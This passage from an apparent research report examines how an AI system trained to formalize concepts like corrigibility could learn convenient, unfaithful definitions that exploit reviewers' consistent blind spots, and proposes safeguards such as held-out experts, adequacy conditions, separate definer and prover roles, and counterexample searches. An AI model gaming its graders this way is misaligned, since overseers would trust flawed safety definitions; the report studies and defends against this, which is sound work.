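Suppose there are 100 equally common types of convenient definition, and the reviewers always reject 86 of them and always approve the other 14. At first they reject 86% of convenient definitions, as in the fourth row of the table. But each of the 14 approved types earns a reward of 0.8, compared with about 0.09 for faithful definitions. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the weight of the approved types by exp(8), or nearly 3,000. The share of convenient definitions rises to about 95% instead of 13%, and the reviewers approve almost all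 of them. Testing the reviewers before training would not have revealed this problem, because they would still have rejected 86% of convenient definitions.

This is an extreme case, because real judges are not perfectly consistent and the AI researcher would have to write the approved types often enough for training to reinforce them. Huang and colleagues found no sign of this effect, though their training run was small. Some people think they see it in released models. Based on his impression from using GPT-6.2 Astra rather than on measurement, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model seems very good at pursuing "what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user wanted.

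Developers can check for the problem by keeping some expert reviewers out of training. If the training reviewers approve more and more definitions while the outside experts don't, the AI researcher is probably learning what the training reviewers miss. Developers could then correct the reward and retrain, but they would have to keep the outside experts' verdicts out of the new reward or find other experts for the next check. Otherwise, training could teach the AI researcher what those experts miss too.

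## Testing a definition with counterexamples and adequacy conditions

Reviewing a definition is easier if reviewers set adequacy conditions, the requirements it must meet, before they see it. They can also have a second AI system look for cases where the definition doesn't match the target concept. Both safeguards work best when somebody already knows the right answers. Nobody has a complete set of answers for corrigibility or causation, but people often agree about particular cases, and both safeguards can use those cases.

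### Tarski's condition for truth

The best-known adequacy condition is Alfred Tarski's requirement for definitions of truth, which he illustrates with the sentence "snow is white" in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics* (1944). An acceptable definition must imply that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and must imply the matching equivalence for every other sentence of the language. The quotation marks turn the words into a name for the sentence instead of a statement about snow.

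Tarski also required that the definition not use the word "true", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*. Corcoran and Weber point out in *Tarski's Convention T* that it must also imply that only sentences are true.

These conditions leave no room for choosing a convenient definition, because any two definitions that meet them agree about which sentences are true. Under both, "snow is white" is true exactly when snow is white, and the same reasoning applies to every other sentence.

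An AI researcher rewarded for proofs might prefer to define a true sentence as one that has a proof. Tarski's condition rules out this definition because the equivalence it requires fails for true sentences that have no proof. All but the most elementary mathematical theories have such sentences.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Tarski's Theory of Truth* notes that one can prove a definition of truth adequate once the condition is in place. No such proof shows that Turing's machines capture everything a person can compute by following rules, although the case for it is strong. People still have to accept the condition, but that is much easier than judging a whole definition. Tarski mentions a survey in which only 15% of people agreed that "true" meant "agreeing with reality" to them, while 90% agreed that "it is snowing" is true if and only if it is snowing. People writing conditions for corrigibility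 would probably also agree more about particular agents than about general formulas.

Some sets of conditions are impossible to meet. If a language contains the sentence "This sentence is not true", Tarski's condition requires that sentence to be true if and only if it is not true. Tarski avoided the contradiction by defining truth for one language in a second, richer language. Conditions for corrigibility could conflict in less obvious ways, and an AI researcher could then earn the reward only by cheating. Developers can prevent this by also rewarding a proof, checked in Lean, that the conditions contradict each other.

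### Conditions for the off-switch example

In the off-switch example, every agent counted as safe because the model had no state in which anyone pressed the switch. A person could have prevented this by writing two statements beforehand and requiring the AI researcher to prove them about its own definition:

```
theorem defiant_agent_unsafe : ¬ Safe (fun _ => False) := sorry

theorem obedient_agent_safe : Safe Pressed := sorry
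```

The first statement is that an agent that never halts is not safe. The second is that an agent that halts exactly when someone has pressed the switch is safe. The researcher has to replace each `sorry` with a proof. It can't prove the first statement in the original model, because even an agent that never halts is safe there. The second statement guards against the opposite mistake, a definition so strict that no agent meets it.

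These two conditions could both still hold if "halts" became "halts at some later time", so the person would need a third condition about an agent that keeps working for a thousand years. The conditions also rely on `Pressed` meaning what its name suggests. A researcher could add a state called "pressed" that represents something else, so someone else should supply the model or check it.

Conditions like these can also help people choose between published definitions. Suppose people agree in advance that an agent isn't corrigible if it disconnects its off switch and would ignore any request that got through. Carey and Everitt's stronger obedience condition rules out such an agent, but their weaker one doesn't.

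People who won't share credit for the proof should write the adequacy conditions, like the definition's purpose, before anyone knows which definitions make the theorems easy. The Yang–Mills committee wrote its stronger tests after receiving OpenAI's submission, but it was assessing someone else's claim.

### Rewarding a specification for rejecting wrong outputs

*SpecRL*, which gives trivial specifications no reward, makes a similar test part of training. The system trains models to write specifications for existing Dafny programs, in four steps:

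1. An AI model suggests inputs for a program, and the system runs the program to get the real outputs.
2. An AI model suggests plausible wrong outputs for the same inputs.
3. The model in training writes a specification. It earns 0.05 for usable code, another 0.15 if the code compiles, and another 0.30 if the verifier accepts it.
4. A specification that passes verification earns up to 0.50 more, in proportion to the share of wrong outputs it rejects.

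Suppose a program should find the largest number in a list, and the input is 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. The right output is 5, so 3, 14 and 100 are all wrong. If the specification requires only that the output be at least as large as every number in the list, it rejects 3 but accepts 14 and 100. If it also requires the output to be in the list, it rejects all three.

The largest model had 7 billion parameters and made eight attempts at each of 232 test programs. Training raised the share of programs with a verified answer from 11.2% to 16.8%. The share of wrong outputs that the model's specifications rejected rose from 21.4% to 27.0%, but most wrong outputs still passed.

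For comparison, the researchers also trained the model with a reward like Yan and colleagues', based on whether a specification is at least as strong as a reference. The share of wrong outputs rejected then fell slightly, to 20.0%. A weak reference can limit how much a model improves. For one program that searches a list for a name, the reference specification rejected only two of eight wrong outputs. The model trained with the reference reward wrote a specification that rejected five, which was enough for full reward. The model trained on wrong outputs could still get a higher reward by improving, and its specification rejected all eight.

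Rewarding a model only for rejecting wrong outputs can instead make it too strict. When the researchers removed the reward for verification from a smaller model's training, the share of wrong outputs rejected rose from 22.2% to 29.4% on single attempts, but the verifier accepted fewer answers than before any reinforcement learning. An AI researcher rewarded only for excluding bad agents could similarly define corrigibility so strictly that nothing qualifies. The conditions therefore need to include cases the definition must accept.

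SpecRL can produce wrong outputs cheaply because running the program gives the right output. The researchers made 58,256 tests for about $250. No program can produce the right verdict on whether an agent is corrigible, so people would have to judge each case.

### Checking whether later results can use a definition

*Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* (Pan, Szegedy and colleagues, 2026) tests definitions by what later mathematics requires of them. Its benchmark, ReuseBench, covers eight theories from subjects such as random walks and error-correcting codes. It has 102 definitions and 410 later statements, arranged in five layers from basic properties to research results.

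Five AI models each wrote two sets of definitions for every theory. GPT-5.6 Sol then tried to state, but not prove, the later results using those definitions. A set failed if any later statement required a revised definition, a workaround or an unfaithful wording.

When the models worked from the original textbook wording, 40% of their sets passed. The rate ranged from 25% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 50% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. With clarified wording, the overall rate rose to 77.5%, and every set by Claude Fable 5.1 passed. However, the clarified wording drew on the later statements, which Pan and colleagues had used to find edge cases that the textbooks left out. Nobody could do that for a new theory of corrigibility, since the later statements wouldn't exist yet.

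Many problems appeared only in later layers. With the textbook wording, about 6% of the basic properties exposed a problem with the definitions, compared with 13% of the research results. But the basic properties still helped predict whether a set of definitions would pass. An AI judge given only the definitions predicted this with 65% accuracy, hardly better than the 62% it would have scored by always predicting success. Adding formal statements of the basic properties raised its accuracy to 85%, and adding further layers didn't improve it.

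Stating the basic properties and running the judge cost about 11% as much as writing the definitions. This requires no proofs, so people can do it before anyone works on a theorem that depends on a bad definition. For corrigibility, they might ask for a formal statement that a corrigible agent's copies are also corrigible. If the definition can't express this, it probably leaves out something important.

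ReuseBench measures whether a definition is usable, which isn't quite the same as whether it is faithful. A faithful definition can be awkward to build on, and a convenient one can pass if none of the later statements involves the cases it gets wrong.

### Separating the definer from the prover

In the selection argument, convenient definitions have an advantage because the system that chooses the definition also earns the reward for the proof. Developers can remove this advantage by giving the two jobs to separate systems. One system, the definer, earns rewards for meeting the adequacy conditions and winning reviewers' approval. Another, the prover, earns rewards for proofs but can't change the definition it receives.

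In the earlier illustrative calculation, one system did both jobs, and the convenient share rose from 10% to 71%. A definer rewarded only for approval would instead earn 0.9 for a faithful definition and 0.5 for a convenient one. At β = 0.1, training would then multiply the odds of a convenient definition by exp(−4), and the share would fall from 10% to 0.2%.

This result assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are random. Suppose instead that they always approve half of the kinds of convenient definition and always reject the others. The approved kinds then earn 1, slightly more than the 0.9 for faithful definitions, and the share of convenient definitions rises to about 13%. If a single system did both jobs, that share would rise to more than 98% with the same reviewers. Separating the jobs therefore greatly reduces the harm from reviewers' mistakes, even when those mistakes are consistent.

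The model that writes definitions must be separate from the one that proves theorems, because training a single model on proofs also changes how it writes definitions. Even with separate models, people who keep only the definitions that led to theorems are selecting for convenience without any training. But usefulness still matters, because a definition that supports no theorems is worth little. One compromise is to reward the definer when others can state later results faithfully using its definition, as in ReuseBench, regardless of how easy those results are to prove.

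### Searching for counterexamples

Adequacy conditions cover only the problems that people think of in advance. A counterexample search can find others. It could work like this:

1. The definer submits a definition and can't change it during the search.
2. A second AI system, the searcher, describes a case both in ordinary language and in the formal model.
3. A computer works out whether the case meets the definition.
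4. A judge who hasn't seen the computer's result decides whether the target concept applies to the case.
5. If the two answers differ, the searcher earns a reward and the definer has to revise the definition.

The judge works without the computer's result because people who know what a definition implies may talk themselves into accepting it.

Philosophers and computer scientists have been doing something similar with actual causation for decades. Actual causation concerns particular events, such as whether one throw broke one bottle, rather than general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". The simplest definition is the but-for test, under which *c* caused *e* if *e* would not have happened without *c*. It is easy to reason with because one only has to remove *c* and see whether *e* still happens.

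*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes a well-known counterexample to the but-for test. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. The bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the test, although it clearly broke the bottle.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a better definition in 2001. They describe a situation with variables and equations:

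- Suzy's rock hits the bottle if she throws.
- Billy's rock hits the bottle if he throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit it.
- The bottle shatters if either rock hits it.

Their definition applies the but-for test in an imagined situation, where some of the other variables may have different values. If Billy doesn't throw, whether the bottle shatters depends on Suzy, so her throw can count as a cause. This test alone would also make Billy's throw a cause, because one can imagine that Suzy doesn't throw. The definition rules that out by also requiring that the cause still produce the effect when one returns any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Billy's rock didn't actually hit the bottle, and if it misses while Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle stays whole.

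Other cases led to further changes. In 2003 Mark Hopkins and Pearl described a case in which one person loads a second person's gun, the second person doesn't fire it, and a third person kills a prisoner with another gun. Under the 2001 definition, loading the unused gun was a cause of death, because it would have mattered if the second person had fired and the third hadn't. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 version requires the effect to happen even if one makes only some of the imagined changes. If one changes only the third person's action, nobody fires and the prisoner lives, so loading the gun no longer counts as a cause.

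The 2005 version had problems too. If a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but nobody has poisoned it, the antidote counts as a cause of the person's survival because it would have mattered if there had been poison. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) added assumptions about what normally happens, which can exclude far-fetched imagined situations.

Halpern's simpler 2015 version lets us hold other variables at their actual values but not change them to anything else. Suzy's throw is still a cause, because Billy's rock actually missed, and if we hold that fixed, the bottle shatters only if she throws. The antidote alone is no longer a cause, because there was no poison and the definition doesn't let us suppose there was.

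The table compares the definitions on six cases from Halpern's paper, without assumptions about what is normal. The second column gives the ordinary judgment as he reports it.

| Possible cause | Ordinary judgment | But-for test | 2001 | 2005 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loading a gun that nobody fires | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| An antidote when there is no poison | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
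| The odd switch out, on a lamp that lights if any two of three switches match | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The second vote in a ranch election | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| An antidote, when the assassin adds poison only because of it | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The but-for test agrees with ordinary judgment in four of the six cases, as many as the 2015 definition. A definition on which nothing ever causes anything would also agree in four. Critics devised most of these cases to show that the Halpern–Pearl definitions count too many things as causes, so the set favors any definition that counts few. A reward based on how many known cases a definition gets right could therefore produce a very bad definition.

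In the ranch election, five people choose between a round-up and staying at the campfire. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the other four all disagree with the first, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote for the round-up and the rest vote to stay, so the round-up wins. Halpern thinks both votes for the round-up were causes, but his 2015 definition counts only the first. If the second person had voted to stay, the other four would all have disagreed with the first, so the round-up would still have won. Halpern gets the answer he wants by adding variables that record which rule decided the election. As in the off-switch example, the result depends on the model as well as the definition.

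### The computational cost of each repair

Revising a definition to avoid counterexamples can make it harder to use. Suppose someone wants to know whether a single event was a cause in a model with ten other binary variables. The but-for test requires only one check. For the other definitions, the table gives the estimated number of combinations a brute-force search would cover, along with the formal difficulty of the general problem.

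| Definition | Options for each other variable | Combinations | General difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4 | About 1 million | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| 2005 | 6 | About 60 million | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| 2015 | 2 | About 1,000 | D₁ᴾ-complete |

Under the 2015 definition, one either holds each variable at its actual value or leaves it free, so ten variables give 2¹⁰ combinations. Under the 2001 definition, one can set a variable to 0 or 1, or leave it free and then either return it to its actual value or not. The 2005 definition adds the choice of whether to keep each imagined change.

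The last column compares how hard the problems are in the worst case. Under the 2015 definition, a computer can quickly check a proposed set of variables to hold fixed, although finding the right set may take a long time. Under the 2001 definition, even checking a proposed imagined situation can be slow. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, proved that the 2005 change made the general problem harder still. One reason is that, under the 2005 version, some causes consist of several events, so a check must also rule out any smaller group. In 2008, Halpern disproved his and Pearl's original claim that single events were always enough.

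Halpern's 2015 version fits more of the cases in the table than the 2005 version and is also easier to compute. So a more faithful definition can also be more convenient, and a preference for easy proofs could sometimes lead an AI researcher to a better one. However, the but-for test is easier than any of these definitions, and an AI researcher rewarded only for proofs would have little reason to give it up because it gets the Suzy and Billy case wrong.

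### AI systems on both sides of the search

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested whether AI models could improve definitions of everyday concepts in this way. They chose 20 concepts, including "friend", "game" and "to lie", and wrote a simple definition of each. One model proposed a counterexample, another revised the definition, and the process repeated.

In one version of the experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. The average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but accuracy ratings from an AI judge stopped improving after the second round. The share of counterexamples that the judge considered valid fell from 48% to 9%. Despite instructions not to merely list exceptions, the models wrote longer definitions that increasingly read like lists of special cases.

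The accuracy ratings don't support attributing the fall in valid counterexamples to nearly perfect definitions. The models also kept revising in response to invalid counterexamples, which could make a sound definition worse. In a separate run with Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides, the requirement that an expert understand principles was added to or removed from the definition of "expert" about four times per chain of revisions.

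The AI judge accepted too many counterexamples. Five reviewers, all philosophers or linguists, checked 60 counterexamples from the Claude Opus 4.5 run and accepted 32% on average, while the judge accepted 60%. The published counts imply that an individual reviewer agreed with only 47% of the judge's acceptances but 90% of its rejections. So an AI judge like this one could discard weak counterexamples, but people should review the ones it accepts before anyone changes a definition.

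These models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody had trained them for this task. Rewarding a model for valid counterexamples might make it much better at finding them. But if the AI judge decided which ones were valid, the model could also learn to write cases that only the judge would accept.

### Definitions that fit only the known cases

An AI researcher could define a corrigible agent as one that appears on a list of approved examples. This definition would match every case on the list without explaining what makes an agent corrigible. Less extreme ad hoc fixes are harder to recognize, but a long series of exceptions is a warning sign. By contrast, Halpern's rule about actual values handled both the antidote and lamp cases, which suggests it captures something the earlier versions missed.

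Training can encourage patching because a fixed set of conditions always misses the same kinds of definition, as does a judge that repeats its mistakes. Suppose we add conditions to the earlier calculation in which one system does both jobs, and they reject 90% of the kinds of convenient definition but always miss the rest. The convenient share after training is then about 22% instead of 71%, but at β = 0.05 it is still about 85%.

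Test cases kept secret from the AI researcher can reveal whether it is fitting its definitions to the training cases instead of the concept, much as reviewers kept out of training can reveal that a model is exploiting its judges. The sign is that its definitions improve on the training cases but not on the secret ones. Developers have to keep the secret cases out of the reward, so they need a supply of new ones.

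### Disputed cases

Some cases have no agreed answer. In one proposed counterexample from Drucker and Mahowald's study, a mother tells her child, "You left the milk out again." The working definition of "accuse" was to say that someone did something wrong. Three of the five reviewers thought the counterexample was valid, one thought the definition handled the case correctly, and one found the definition ambiguous. Across all 60 counterexamples, pairs of reviewers agreed on validity between 57% and 78% of the time.

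In an example from Halpern, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and 80 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. Under his 2015 definition, only the first company caused the deaths, but courts typically want to hold the second partly responsible. He thinks the right answer is unclear, and he writes that he knows "no way to argue convincingly" that any definition is the right one.

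Neither held-out cases nor a different searcher can settle such disputes. Tarski advised accepting that one word can stand for several concepts, defining each clearly, and giving them different names. In training, it is safest to reward an AI researcher only on cases where people broadly agree, and to have it report what its definition implies about the others. Otherwise, the reward would depend on which judge reviewed the case.

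### Too many possible cases

The philosopher Clark Glymour and colleagues, who devised the ranch election, argued in 2010 that philosophers were drawing conclusions about causation from a tiny fraction of the possible cases. Five voters choosing between two options can vote in 32 ways. A voting rule assigns one of two outcomes to each combination of votes, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules. A sixth voter raises the number to about 18 quintillion.

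Human researchers can also take a long time to find the important cases, and a training reward can't be delayed that long. Hitchcock lists 15 works published between 2001 and 2021 that tried to refine Pearl's definitions of actual causation, and calls the list incomplete.

Computers can search small models for cases in which two definitions disagree, without being given the right answers. At least one of the definitions must be wrong about each of these cases, so people need to judge only those. As with the definitions of computability, this works best if the two definitions are unlikely to share a mistake.

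### Blind spots that the searcher shares

A searcher trained on the same texts as the definer may overlook the same cases. Suppose three searchers each have a 60% chance of finding a given fault. If they work independently, all three miss it about 6% of the time. But if 30% of faults are invisible to all of them, and each finds about 86% of the others, each searcher still finds 60% of faults overall, while all three miss about 30%.

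We can't tell from Drucker and Mahowald's results whether using different systems helps. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked alone, 36% of the counterexamples it proposed were valid, compared with 21% for the mixed group, but it was also more capable than some of the other models. These percentages also don't measure how many faults the systems missed.

Developers can estimate how many faults a search for counterexamples misses by planting some. A person who works separately from the AI systems writes definitions with known faults, such as a model in which nobody presses the off switch, and counts how many of those faults the searchers find. The estimate covers only the kinds of fault that this person can imagine, so it helps to involve people from other fields. For corrigibility, these could include operators who have had to shut down a real system that kept running.
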